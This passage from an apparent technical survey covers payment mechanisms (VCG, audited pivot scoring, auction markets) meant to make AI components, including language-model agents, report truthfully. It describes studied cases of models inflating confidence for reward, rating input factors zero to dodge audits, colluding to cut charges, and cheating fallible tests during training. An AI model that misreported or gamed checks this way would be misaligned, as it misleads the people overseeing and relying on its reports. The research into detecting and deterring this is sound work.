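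The subtracted term plays the same role as $h_i$ in the Groves payment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls the VCG payment and the difference reward the same formula, with absence as the default action. This is correct if the "action" is the component's report, but it is easy to remove the component in the wrong way.

To compute a difference reward, the designer holds the other agents' actions fixed and deletes one agent. For the robot's decision, this would mean deleting component 1 while still sending the robot to A. The other two components get nothing from A, so component 1 would seem to have no effect on them and would pay nothing. It could then report 6 when A was worth only 4 to it, and get A without paying. This happens because component 1's report helped to choose A, so the part of the calculation held fixed depends on that report. The pivot charge instead holds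 the other components' reports fixed and lets the coordinator choose again without component 1. The coordinator would choose B, which is worth 5 to the other two, so component 1 pays 5. If A is worth 6 to component 1, its payoff is $6-5=1$ rather than 6.

The bar problem avoids this because no coordinator reacts to what an agent does, and all the agents choose at once. When actions have later consequences, the designer has to remove those consequences along with the action. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) sets everything the agent's action affected to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, without working out what the other agents would have done instead.

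Every choice of $h_i$ makes honesty optimal, but work on difference rewards shows that some choices make this easier for a component to learn from its payments. Parkes combines the Groves payment with the difference reward so that simple learning agents can learn to report honestly.

### Decisions in sequence

So far the coordinator has made only one decision. If it makes several, a component's report today can change the situation in which the coordinator computes tomorrow's charges. *Optimal Coordination of Loosely-Coupled Self-Interested Robots* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006) imagines prospectors who each send a robot to the same stretch of riverbed, where an agency directs the robots to maximise the total gold. The agency knows each robot's possible states, the gold it extracts in each one, and the chances of moving between them, but it doesn't know which state a robot is currently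 in.

In the basic mechanism, every robot reports its state at each step. The agency then carries out the joint action that is best for the group in the long run and pays each robot the amount of gold that all the others extracted in that step, according to the reports. Each robot's income therefore equals the group's income, which the agency's plan already maximises if the agency knows the true states.

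Honesty is a fairly robust equilibrium here. Whatever anyone reported in the past, a robot does best by reporting truthfully from now on, provided that the others are truthful from now on. Honesty isn't a dominant strategy, because if another robot keeps reporting a false state, the agency's plan is no longer the best one, and an honest robot might do better by correcting the plan with a false report of its own.

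With $n$ robots, the agency pays out $n-1$ times the value of all the gold. An ordinary pivot charge would reduce this, but if the agency recomputed it from the current state, a robot could gain by steering the others into a poor state, because it would then owe less for displacing them. Cavallo and colleagues avoid this by fixing the charge at the start. The agency uses the models and the known initial state to work out what the other robots can expect to earn under the plan, and deducts the equivalent per-step amount at every step. It doesn't work out a new plan without the robot. Omitting that step would be a mistake in the single decision above, but it does no harm here because the agency uses no report to compute the charge.

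With this charge, the payments cancel on average, so each robot can expect to keep exactly what it extracts. But this holds only for expectations formed at the start. The companion paper of the same year, *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, gives an example in which robot 2 earns 0.4 per step, while robot 1 will end up permanently earning either 0 or 1 per step, with equal probability. Robot 2 receives whatever robot 1 earns and pays a charge of 0.5. If robot 1 ends up with 0, robot 2 loses 0.1 at every step from then on. Robot 2 still does best by reporting honestly if it takes part, but its owner would rather withdraw. If the world returns to a known state from time to time, say every morning, the agency can reset the charges and owners will be willing to sign up again.

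The agency also has to find the best joint plan, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. Cavallo and colleagues avoid this problem in a special case where only one robot acts at a time and no robot can choose between actions. The agency can then give each robot a score that depends only on that robot's state, and let the robot with the highest score act.

### Learning the charges

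A coordinator of trained components often lacks the models that the agency has. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (Lyu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) does without them and assumes a different kind of private information. The coordinator can see the state, and each component has a fixed reward function that it may misreport. If the coordinator knows how the environment behaves, the components report once and the coordinator then picks one policy for the whole episode. This is a single decision again, so the proof above applies with policies in place of outcomes, and honesty is a dominant strategy.

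The pivot charge is hard to estimate if the coordinator has to learn how the environment behaves. The charge depends on how well the others would do under the policy the coordinator would choose without component $i$, which it never actually follows. Ordinary reinforcement learning gathers data mainly about policies that look good for the whole group, so it may learn little about this one. The algorithm of Lyu and colleagues therefore begins by exploring the environment widely without regard to reward. This phase takes about $T^{2/3}$ of the $T$ rounds, or 10,000 out of a million.

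Truthfulness then holds only asymptotically. The total a component can gain by lying over $T$ rounds grows more slowly than $T$, whatever the others report, so its average gain per round approaches zero. But the total can keep growing, and the result doesn't rule out profitable lies in the early rounds. A component that trains mostly on those rounds could still learn to misreport.

Over $T$ rounds, the loss in total value, compared with a coordinator that knew the environment from the start, grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. The loss per round falls as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no charges to estimate, can keep the loss to about $T^{1/2}$. Lyu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the $T^{2/3}$ rate for the group, the components and the coordinator all at once. All these rates are for settings where the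 rewards and the dynamics are linear in a set of known features.

While its estimates are uncertain, the coordinator also has to decide whether to err towards higher charges, which favour itself, or lower charges, which favour the components.

### Budgets, shortcuts and collusion

In the three-component example, the decision is worth 6, but the coordinator collects 5, which leaves the components with a joint payoff of 1. The coordinator can't hand the 5 back in equal shares, because component 2 could then gain by reporting 3.9 for B instead of 3. A would still win, but component 1's charge would rise to 5.9, and component 2's share would rise by 0.3.

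When the components must do work to produce an outcome, VCG can run a deficit instead. *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures* (Zhang and de Weerdt) describes an agent that earns 10 if a task gets done. It can do the first half itself at a cost of 8, and a second agent can do the rest at a cost of 1. Without the second agent, the first would miss a profit of 2, so the second receives 2. By the same rule, the first agent pays 1 for the cost it causes the second. The coordinator therefore pays out 1 more than it collects, which equals the plan's entire profit after both agents' costs.

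When the payments are only numbers in a training objective, they don't have to balance, because nobody has to fund a deficit or loses money to a surplus. Groves similarly notes that his managers' compensation can be treated as a score rather than as money. Balance matters if the components belong to outside firms. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026), a study of electricity users who trade cuts in their supply, uses VCG only as a benchmark because its payments may not balance and because it requires solving the allocation problem once with everybody and again with each participant left out in turn.

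If the problem is too hard to solve exactly even once, the coordinator may have to use a shortcut, and the proof can fail. Suppose that A is worth 4 to component 1 and that the coordinator picks the room with the highest single report instead of the highest total. It picks A, although B has the higher total. If it also uses the shortcut to work out what would happen without component 1, it charges component 1 5, so component 1 loses 1 by being honest. Component 2 can report 4.5 for B and win. It then pays 2 for a room worth 3, so it gains 1 by lying. The lie also corrects the coordinator's mistake. One safe shortcut is to draw up a shorter list of outcomes before seeing any reports and choose the best of those exactly. The proof still holds, though the best outcome overall may not be on the list.

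Collusion is a problem even when the coordinator chooses exactly. Groves assumes that the managers act separately, and the dominant-strategy proof covers only one component's report at a time. With the original values, if components 2 and 3 both report 7 for B, B wins 14 to 6. Without component 2, B would still win 7 to 6, so component 2 pays nothing, and the same is true of component 3. Together they gain 5, while the total value falls from 6 to 5.

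Neither component gains from its own lie. If component 3 reports 7, component 2 gets B without charge whether it reports 7 or its true 3, and its lie only removes component 3's charge. Components that each train only on their own payoff therefore have no direct reason to keep up the arrangement. Two components do have a reason if they share an owner or a training reward, and so does an owner who can enter the same component twice under different names, since each copy's lie can remove the other's charge.

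### When one component knows what an outcome is worth to another

The assumption that values are private is a strong one for components that observe the same scene or draw on the same data. Suppose A is worth 6 to component 1 if the door to room A is open and 2 if it is locked. Only component 2 has a sensor that can tell which. Component 1 honestly reports both numbers, and component 2 reports the state of the door.

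If the door is locked and component 2 reports this, the robot drives to B. Leaving aside $h_i$, which is the same either way, component 2 gets 3 from the room and a payment of 2 for component 3's value, for a total of 5. If it instead reports that the door is open, the robot drives to A. Component 2 then gets nothing from the room but receives a payment of 6 for the value that component 1 supposedly gets there. So it gains 1 from a false report, while the true total falls from 5 to 2.

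The proof fails because it assumes that component 2 can influence its payment only by changing the outcome. Here, component 2's report also changes the value that the coordinator attributes to component 1.

Waiting for the result solves the problem in this example. Once the robot has reached A, component 1 finds that the trip was worth only 2, and the coordinator pays component 2 on that basis. Lying now earns component 2 a total of 2 instead of the 5 it could have earned honestly. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, generalized this idea into a two-stage mechanism. Earlier work had proved that no mechanism can achieve the best outcome when values depend on one another in this way and each participant's information is independent. Mezzetti pointed out that these proofs implicitly assumed participants could not observe their own payoffs before the payments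 were final. In his mechanism, the participants report their information, the coordinator chooses the outcome, the participants observe and report what it was worth to them, and the coordinator then settles the payments. Honesty in both stages is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

The second report is the weak point, because component 1's payment doesn't depend on what it says the trip was worth. It has no incentive to lie or to tell the truth, so training it on payments would not push the second report towards the truth. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* adds a strict incentive to make this report truthfully, but gives up the guarantee that each participant's strategy remains optimal at every later stage, including after somebody has deviated. The coordinator doesn't need the second report if it can measure the realised reward itself,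 as it often can with policies whose reward functions the designer wrote.

Outside firms may also refuse to join. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) shows that, in an example with one buyer and one seller, the two-stage mechanism never guarantees that both want to take part.

*Informational size and two-stage mechanisms* describes a method that doesn't require waiting for results. The coordinator first collects the information that matters to several participants, such as the state of the door, and reveals it to everyone. Each participant then knows what the outcomes are worth to it, so values are private again and the coordinator can use VCG. This works if each participant's information is only a small part of what the group knows, because a small reward is then enough to make it honest in the first step. Component 2 doesn't meet this condition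 because it has the only sensor.

Paying on results also helps when a component can fail to do what it promised. In Zhang and de Weerdt's example, if the coordinator pays in advance, the second agent can take its 2, skip the work and save the cost of 1. It can't do this if payment depends on the outcome. But if it still fails, the first agent may already have spent 8 on its half of the task, and can lose heavily through no fault of its own. Zhang and de Weerdt prove that when agents can deliberately fail and their tasks depend on one another, no mechanism can both choose the best plan and make honesty a dominant strategy. They settle for an equilibrium, in which the coordinator fines a failing agent more than it could have gained and compensates the others. The coordinator must be able to detect who failed, and even then it can't distinguish a deliberate failure from an accident.

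## Do scores and charges together work for language-model components?

An accuracy score rewards a component for reporting its exact estimate, but it hardly penalises a small lie that moves the report across a cutoff. A pivot charge penalises a component for displacing a better rival, but gives it no reason to choose the truthful report over others that lead to the same outcome. Zhou and colleagues combine the two in the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism. They tested it in simulations and on language models that could look up what each report would earn. On models given only the payoffs, they tested simpler payments but not the full mechanism.

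### The payment, term by term

The coordinator has a few places to fill. Component $i$ offers material that will turn out relevant ($y_i=1$) or irrelevant ($y_i=0$). It privately puts the chance of relevance at $q_i$ and reports $r_i$. Let $x_i(a)$ be the weight of the place that component $i$ gets under allocation $a$, or zero if it gets none. The coordinator chooses the allocation that maximises the sum of $x_j(a)\,r_j$ over all components. Component $i$ gains $G_i(a)$ from its place, however good its material is, and the coordinator then pays it

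$$T_i = -G_i(a) - \Big[H_i - \sum_{j\ne i} x_j(a)\,r_j\Big] + \frac{z_i}{\varepsilon_i}\,x_i(a)\,y_i + \frac{z_i}{\varepsilon_i}\,\eta\,S(r_i,y_i).$$

The first term cancels the gain from selection, as in Boutilier's compensation rule. The second is the pivot charge, where $H_i$ is the highest total the others could have reached without component $i$. The last two terms depend on an audit. With probability $\varepsilon_i$, the coordinator finds out whether the material is relevant, and $z_i$ is 1 if it does this and 0 if it doesn't. An audited component receives the weight of its place if its material is relevant, plus a Brier score with weight $\eta$.

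The outcome credit, $x_i(a)\,y_i$, gives the component a benefit to weigh against the pivot charge. Without it, a place would be worth nothing to the component once the coordinator had taken back the gain from selection, so the component would avoid any place that carried a charge. The credit makes a place worth $x_i(a)\,q_i$ to the component on average, which is also the value the coordinator can expect from that place.

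Component C in the six-agent example has a private estimate of 0.55. Here, both places and the Brier score have a weight of 1. If C reports 0.65, it displaces B. It gains one unit for the place and loses it again. The others could have had 1.40 without C but now have only A's 0.80, so C is charged the difference of 0.60. On average, C gains 0.55 in outcome credit and loses 0.01 in accuracy by misreporting. It ends up 0.06 worse off than if it had reported 0.55 and stayed out.

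Computing the charges takes little work here. Removing a selected component moves every component below it up one place, so the coordinator can work out all the charges from a single sorted list without solving the problem again for each component.

### Why the truth is the only best report

The factor $z_i/\varepsilon_i$ averages 1, so the audits drop out of the expected payoff. Adding $G_i(a)$ to the payment cancels the first term. What remains is

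$$U_i(r_i) = \Big[x_i(a)\,q_i + \sum_{j\ne i} x_j(a)\,r_j\Big] - H_i + \eta\,\bar S(r_i;q_i),$$

where $\bar S(r_i;q_i)$ is the expected Brier score and the allocation $a$ depends on $r_i$. If the component reports $q_i$, the sum that the coordinator maximises is the one in square brackets, so no other report can make the bracket larger. The component cannot change $H_i$. Any other report lowers the expected Brier score by the square of the misreport. Therefore

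$$U_i(q_i) - U_i(r_i) \;\ge\; \eta\,(r_i-q_i)^2,$$

which is positive for every false report. Nothing in the argument restricts what the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy and the unique best response. The difficulty with the locked door in the robot example doesn't arise either, because each component reports only on its own material and can't change the value that the coordinator attributes to anybody else's.

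The inequality also limits the misreport of a component that optimises imperfectly. If its report's payoff is within $\delta$ of the best possible, the misreport is at most $\sqrt{\delta/\eta}$. A component that can calculate each payoff only to within $\xi$ may choose a report whose payoff is up to $2\xi$ below the best, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{2\xi/\eta}$. With a weight of $\eta = 1$, payoff errors of only 0.005 allow a misreport of up to 0.10.

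This bound comes entirely from the Brier score, as does the uniqueness of the best report. If the score were removed, C could report anything below 0.60 without changing its payoff, since the allocation would stay the same. In simulated cases near the cutoff, Zhou and colleagues found that the range of equally good reports averaged 0.459 in width. Without the charge and the credit, the mechanism reduces to Boutilier's rule, under which honesty is already the unique best report, so truthfulness alone does not require the pivot part.

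The full mechanism adds a larger penalty for lies that change the allocation. Suppose C reports just enough to pass B's 0.60. With the stake deducted and a Brier score alone, C loses $0.05^2$, or 0.0025. Under the full mechanism, C also loses the 0.05 by which its material is worse than B's, so its total loss is 21 times as large. As that gap narrows, the Brier loss shrinks with the square of the gap, while the added loss shrinks only in proportion to it.

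The proof takes the material as given, but a component that can choose its material may earn more by submitting something useless. An honest component's expected Brier score is $1-q(1-q)$, which is highest when the result is certain. C earns 0.75 on average by honestly offering its 0.55 material, but it could submit something irrelevant, report 0 and earn 1. Even B, which wins a place, can expect only 0.81. Of the six agents, only A would do better with its real material. Zhou and colleagues leave strategic choice of material to future work. One remedy is Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score, which has an expected value of $q^2$ for an honest component and so rises with the quality of its material.

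The payments are also large compared with what the coordinator gets. If all six are honest, on average it pays out 5.1 units for 1.4 relevant contributions, not counting the selection credit that it awards and takes back. A coordinator paying outside firms in money would need a smaller $\eta$ or a different score.

### Paying on a sample of results

Somebody has to check whether material is relevant, and checking everything may take more effort than the selection is worth. Zhou and colleagues therefore audit each component at random, including those the coordinator didn't select, with a probability of 0.3 in most experiments. Dividing by that probability keeps the average payment the same as under full auditing.

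An honest component never loses on average, but it can lose in most rounds. Under the full mechanism, A, with its estimate of 0.80, earns an average of 1.09 by being honest. In 70% of rounds, the coordinator doesn't audit A, and A pays its pivot charge of 0.55 and receives nothing. In another 24%, the audit finds relevant material and A nets 5.98.

If $F$ is the part of the payment that depends on the result, auditing with probability $\varepsilon$ gives that part a variance of

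$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F^2]}{\varepsilon} - (\mathbb{E}[F])^2.$$

When Zhou and colleagues lowered the audit rate to one in ten, the variance of payments rose to 15.4 times its full-audit level in web retrieval and 30.1 times in a database task. The increase exceeds tenfold because $F$ varies fairly little under full auditing, whereas a sparsely audited component usually receives nothing and occasionally receives ten times the normal amount. In more than half of the rounds, the coordinator audited none of the six agents. The proof assumes that a component responds only to its average payment, so none of this would affect such a component.

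The same division makes honest forecasts optimal when a decision maker chooses at random among its options. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance of taking any one action approaches zero. Auditing the rejected material also leads to extreme payments, but the coordinator never has to use material it believes is worse.

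Auditing mainly the components that make strong claims can save money, but it can also reward components for understating their estimates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A language model answers a question and rates how much each part of the input influenced the answer. A verifier replaces a part, checks whether the answer changes, and penalises the squared error of the rating. If the verifier concentrates its checks on highly rated parts, the model can avoid a check by rating a part zero. Even an accurate rating can be penalised when checked, because the verifier estimates each influence from only three replacements. A program that computed the best-scoring ratings set 36.9% of them to zero. When the verifier instead spread a tenth of its checks evenly across all parts, regardless of their ratings, about 98%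 of the ratings became truthful.

The loss there arises because the verifier doesn't divide the penalty by the audit probability, so a report that is checked less often has a smaller expected penalty. Dividing cancels this effect even if the probability depends on the report, as long as it never reaches zero. Chen and colleagues rely on this because the forecasts in their setting influence which action the decision maker takes. Other designs adapt the payments to the checking rule. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) studies spot checks at a fixed rate for students who grade one another's work. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) lets the rate depend on the grades that students report, keeps honesty a dominant strategy, and needs less work from teaching assistants on average. Zhou and colleagues' fixed rate is therefore enough for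 honesty but may lead to more audits than necessary.

When the payment is a training reward, its variance can do harm even if its average is right. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained language models on tasks where an easily run test can be fooled and a reliable check takes many resources. Their training method samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer relative to the rest. In an arithmetic task, they audited 28% of the answers that passed the fallible test and scaled up the penalty for each cheat they caught, from −0.8 to −5.94. This reduced cheating, but final accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than when they left the penalty unscaled and, with the same audit budget, began with the groups that had the fewest passing answers.

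One reason is that the method can divide rewards by their spread within the group, so a single huge penalty raises the relative reward of every other answer, including cheats that escaped the audit. Scaling after that division avoids the bias but still left accuracy 8.0 to 11.5 points behind, while auditing every passing answer came within about two points. Li and colleagues conclude that the randomness of the correction was harmful. Nobody has trained components on the audited pivot payments, but those payments use the same scaling and would probably need similar care.

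### What models do when told the payoffs

Zhou and colleagues drew 200 web queries from Zhong and colleagues' benchmark. For each query, two copies each of the small open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B and two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro competed for two places. In the first runs, the agents read about a payoff and then restated their confidence, without any help in calculating the best answer.

Chance is unlikely to explain either of the rises in confidence mentioned earlier. Confidence rose by 0.218 (95% interval 0.196 to 0.249) when only selection counted, and by 0.070 (95% interval 0.053 to 0.088) with a Brier score added.

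In these experiments a place is worth 1 and the score has a weight of 1, so an agent that can win a place by exaggerating always gains more than it loses on the Brier score. The smaller rise therefore does not mean that the score made honesty the better strategy for these agents. Nearly half of the agents that could have crossed the cutoff stayed below it and gave up a net gain. They may have taken the mention of accuracy as a request to be accurate, or failed to work out that exaggerating would gain them more.

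The agent's honest answer is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues treat the first stated confidence as the agent's private estimate, but acknowledge that it is a proxy. When they repeated the question with no payoff attached, the answers differed from the first by 0.185 on average, only slightly less than the 0.225 under the Brier score. The cutoff is the more informative measure because none of the answers given without a payoff crossed it.

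Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, avoid the proxy by telling the model its true chance of success. The model earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds, but if it fails, it may lose the user's trust in the next round. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. This is good evidence that incentives alone can inflate a report. On real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, the game doubled its overconfidence, from 0.096 to 0.192. The gap in average confidence between its right and wrong answers fell by about half, from 0.285 to 0.139, so a user could not have corrected the reports by subtracting a constant.

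### What models do with a payoff calculator

To test the better payments, Zhou and colleagues gave each agent its initial confidence, its rivals' reports and a tool that lists the expected payoff of every allowed report. The list always includes the initial confidence. The tool doesn't mark the best report, and the agent decides which one to send.

| Payment | Average distance from first confidence | Crossed the cutoff | Allocation matches first confidences |
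|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, stake left in place | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Brier score, stake deducted | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Full mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The calculator made behaviour worse under the flawed payment, raising crossings from 51.6% to 75.3%. When the stake was deducted, the same models reported almost exactly what they had first stated. Most of the improvement therefore comes from removing the reward for selection.

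The simpler rule produced matching allocations more often than the full mechanism, by 7 percentage points (interval 1.5 to 12.5). Models also chose the most profitable report more often under the simpler rule, 93.7% of the time against 86.7%. The simpler rule's payoffs follow a smooth curve with one peak, while the full mechanism's also jump wherever the allocation changes, which may make the list harder to read. The full mechanism had a lower crossing rate, but the difference is perhaps ten agents in the whole experiment. Allocations match only if they have the same two agents in the same order. The full mechanism's crossing rate was 0.8%, so crossings can account for at most about seven of its 29 queries that failed to match. The rest must have other causes, such as the two selected agents swapping places.

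Zhou and colleagues also cite the accuracy of the full mechanism's reports in its favour, since their mean squared error was 0.403, against 0.412 for the simpler rule. But the models' first confidences had an error of 0.414, so if the models had reported them honestly, the error would have been higher than under either rule. The full mechanism's error was lower because the models departed from their first confidences in ways that happened to improve accuracy.

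These runs show that models can pick a good entry from a list of payoffs, but not that a model would work out from a description of the mechanism that honesty has the highest payoff. Zhang and colleagues tested both abilities in five models, using audit rules of their own. When each option on a menu carried its expected payoff, the models almost always switched between hiding and honesty as the audit rule changed. When they had only a description of the rule, they chose the honest option much less often, even where it had the highest payoff.

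### What an optimiser does in place of the models

The strongest results come from replays in which a program chooses the reports instead of a language model. The program takes each agent's first confidence as its private estimate and finds the allowed report with the highest expected payoff, assuming the other five agents report honestly. The replays therefore test the payment rule and its implementation, but not how language models behave.

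In web retrieval, the full mechanism produced the same allocation as honest reports on 99.2% of queries. Its documents scored 0.452 on the ranking measure, compared with 0.453 for honest reports and 0.328 for the Brier score with the stake left in place. The pivot part without the score matched the honest allocation on 70.2% of queries and scored 0.379, because agents indifferent among many reports sometimes sent one that disrupted the ranking when combined with the others.

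The second task used 50 faulty PostgreSQL databases, each with one or two causes. Six specialist agents ran diagnostic queries for different causes and exchanged findings over two rounds. The coordinator then chose two of them for further attention. Replacing the flawed Brier payment with the full mechanism raised the benchmark's success rate for the chosen pair from 0.627 to 0.907. A difference reward reached 0.827 but reproduced the honest allocation in only 19.3% of cases. This reward measures an agent's realised contribution without letting the coordinator choose again, so the proof for pivot charges doesn't cover it.

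The comparison with the flawed payment overstates the mechanism's advantage, because a Brier score of weight 1 can never deter an optimiser from winning a prize of 1. The mechanism has no advantage over the same score with the stake deducted. Under both rules, the optimiser reports every estimate exactly and reproduces the honest allocation every time, as the theory predicts.

The two rules perform differently when the optimiser makes mistakes. Even the most profitable lie that changes the allocation lowers an agent's payoff, by an average of 0.335 under the simpler rule and 0.646 under the full mechanism. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the calculated payoffs, 18.6% of reports changed the allocation under the simpler rule, compared with 11.2% under the full mechanism. The document scores were 0.299 and 0.356 respectively.

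Larger payments explain only a little of this. When Zhou and colleagues raised the weight of the simpler rule's score to 1.43, to give both rules the same range of payoffs, its error rate fell only to 17.2%. Its error rate matched the other rule's at a weight of about 8. That weight multiplies the payments by 8 and the variance that audits add to them by 64.

So the extra margin is real, but its practical value depends on the kind of mistakes a component makes. The full mechanism does better when the calculated payoffs contain random errors. The language models with a calculator had exact payoffs but made other mistakes, and they did better with the simpler rule on matching allocations.

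### When the coordinator misjudges the stake

Both rules require the coordinator to know how much being selected is worth to an agent, and the guarantee covers only benefits that the coordinator controls and knows exactly. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of an error by making selection worth 5% more or less to the agents than the coordinator deducted. The optimiser's exact matches fell from 100% to 46.5% under the full mechanism and to about 15% under the simpler rule.

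The cutoff argument explains both the damage and the gap. If the coordinator deducts 0.05 too little, an agent under the simpler rule gains by exaggerating whenever its estimate is within $\sqrt{0.05}$, or 0.22, of the cutoff. Under the full mechanism, the agent also bears the loss from displacing a better rival, which narrows the range to about 0.07 when second place has a weight of 0.63, as in the experiments. If the coordinator deducts too much, agents just above the cutoff gain by understating their confidence to avoid getting a place.

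A 5% error is modest for a stake that comes from outside, such as the readers that a place brings to a website. The pivot part is most useful here because it reduces the harm from a wrong estimate, though on these figures more than half of the allocations would still differ from the allocation under honest reports.

### Honest reports of poor estimates

Even a perfect mechanism can only get components to report what they believe, and those beliefs may be inaccurate. An agent that always reported 0.50 would have a mean squared error of 0.25. The two Qwen models' first confidences had more than twice that error, so a coordinator would have estimated their chances more accurately by ignoring both and assuming even odds. Only DeepSeek's estimates were more accurate than a constant 0.50.

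Improving the estimates first doesn't necessarily help. Joint discussion made the agents' estimates more accurate but lowered the document score from 0.453 to 0.364. Zhou and colleagues then ran the payments on the revised estimates. The flawed Brier payment lowered the score further, to 0.301, and reproduced the honest allocation on only 2.5% of queries. The full mechanism returned the score to 0.364, the same as truthful reporting of those estimates.

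## Can components buy and sell work among themselves and still bid truthfully?

When a task takes several steps, the coordinator can auction the unfinished work at every step and let the components pay one another, so it doesn't have to work out what each one contributed. The winner buys the work from the component that did the previous step, then does the next step and sells the result. Only the last component collects the reward for the finished task, but the earlier ones receive part of it through the prices they sell at.

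### Early markets inside AI systems

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes a market for a system of if-then rules that trigger one another by posting messages. The system needs a way to credit the early rules that make a later success possible. Each rule has a number called its strength, and it bids a small fraction of that strength when messages satisfy its condition. Rules with more specific conditions bid a larger fraction. The highest bidders act and pay their bids to the rules whose messages triggered them. When a reward arrives, all the rules active at that moment share it. A rule therefore gains strength only if it earns more from rewards and the rules it triggers than it pays to the rules that triggered it.

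This arrangement weeds out what Holland calls parasites. A parasite sends the message that triggers a valuable rule without doing the groundwork that rule depends on. The valuable rule then often fails to act, so the parasite pays its own suppliers, receives nothing and grows weaker. The arrangement is slow, however, because credit moves back only one step each time the whole sequence runs. A rule ten steps before the reward receives credit only after about ten runs, unless some general rule stays active throughout and links the beginning to the end.

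In 1996, Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* introduced a system called Hayek, in which the market price of using a component comes to approximate the future reward from using it. New components can enter only if they are expected to do better than their direct competitors. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, point out that the components in such systems are programs with fixed ways of bidding and don't maximise anything. The market selects among them as some grow rich and others go broke. Such selection can be unstable. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, found a later version of Hayek difficult to reproduce. Even when they started it with five hand-written rules that together solve any problem in its block-stacking task, it made slow progress,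 probably because newly created components always won the auctions.

Later work treated individual neurons as the traders. In 2014, David Balduzzi studied incentives for training a society of rational neurons. In *Neuron as an Agent*, a 2018 workshop paper by Ohsawa, Akuzawa and colleagues, trade takes place within a single time step. But according to Chang and colleagues, nobody had proved that the bidding rules of the earlier markets lead to the best behaviour for the system as a whole. Their 2020 design replaces those fixed rules with bidding policies that each maximise a profit, and they proved that it does lead to the best behaviour for the system.

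### One auction for every step

At step $t$, every component sees the current state and submits a bid $b_i^t$. The highest bidder performs its operation, which produces the next state and perhaps a reward $r_t$. Its profit is

$$u_i^t = r_t + \gamma \max_k b_k^{t+1} - \max_{j\ne i} b_j^t,$$

and every other component's profit at that step is zero. The winner pays the second-highest bid at its own step and receives the highest bid at the next one. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less.

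Suppose a system can answer a question directly, with a 0.70 chance of earning a reward of 1, or retrieve a document first, and that there are no costs or discounting. With the document, one answering component has a 0.80 chance of being right and another has a 0.60 chance. They bid those amounts at the second step, and the better one wins and pays the other's bid, 0.60. The retriever, however, receives the winning bid, 0.80, so retrieval is worth 0.80 to it. It bids that amount at the first step and beats the direct answerer's bid of 0.70. The system therefore chooses the better plan without any component comparing the two.

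The bid of 0.80 equals the reward the system can expect if it retrieves now and makes the best choice at every later step. In reinforcement learning, this is the optimal Q-value of retrieving. If every component bids its Q-value in every state, the highest bidder is always the right one to act.

If the coordinator already knew the Q-values and credited the winner with its Q-value, bidding truthfully would be a dominant strategy, because each step would be an ordinary second-price auction and the earlier proof for VCG would apply. But a coordinator that knew the Q-values wouldn't need an auction. In the market, the retriever's 0.80 comes from what the answerers bid. If they bid no more than 0.30, the retriever receives at most 0.30 and loses money if it pays more than that, so bidding its Q-value is no longer its best response. Truthful bidding is therefore an equilibrium in the market, but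 not a dominant strategy.

For tasks with a fixed last step, Chang and colleagues prove the stronger result that truthful bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly discarding bidding strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the value of winning is just the reward, so truthful bidding is dominant. If the bidders at that step are truthful, the value of winning at the step before is fixed too, so truthful bidding becomes dominant there, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

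### Bubbles and bad equilibria

In the example, the retriever receives 0.80 for the document but the answerer pays only 0.60, and no component pays the other 0.20. Nobody has to fund this gap in training, but it means that nothing limits the winning bid. The better answerer could bid 5 and still pay 0.60. The retriever would then receive 5, so the system would retrieve a document even when the direct answerer was almost certain to be right. Chang and colleagues call this a *market bubble*.

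With real money, the gap would make fraud profitable. An owner with components at both steps could bid 5 for its own document, collect 5 as the seller, and pay only 0.60 as the buyer. The proofs exclude this by assuming that each component considers only its profit from the current transaction.

The second problem can occur even in a single auction. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one component and 2 to another, but they bid 100 and 0. The first component wins, pays the other's bid of 0 and gains 1. The second could win only by bidding more than 100, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so this is an equilibrium, even though the component that values winning less gets to act. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy for both, but neither would earn more by switching to it, so their earnings give a learning algorithm no signal to switch.

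Chang and colleagues address both problems by creating at least two components for every operation, a design they call a cloned Vickrey society. At the truthful equilibrium, two copies of the better answerer both bid 0.80, so the winner pays 0.80 and the retriever receives the same amount. Copies also discourage inflated bids. If the component that bid 100 has a copy that also bids 100, the winner pays 100 for something worth 1 and learns to bid less.

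That last argument requires the copies to bid alike. If they choose their bids independently, it is still an equilibrium for one of them to bid 100 while its copy and everybody else bid 0. In the main experiments, each pair of copies shares one bidding network, so when one inflates its bid, the other usually does too. Chang and colleagues also tried separate networks and noticed little difference in overall performance, probably because their networks draw bids at random from a learned range, so an overbidder occasionally meets a rival bid high enough to make it lose money.

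### What the trained markets learned

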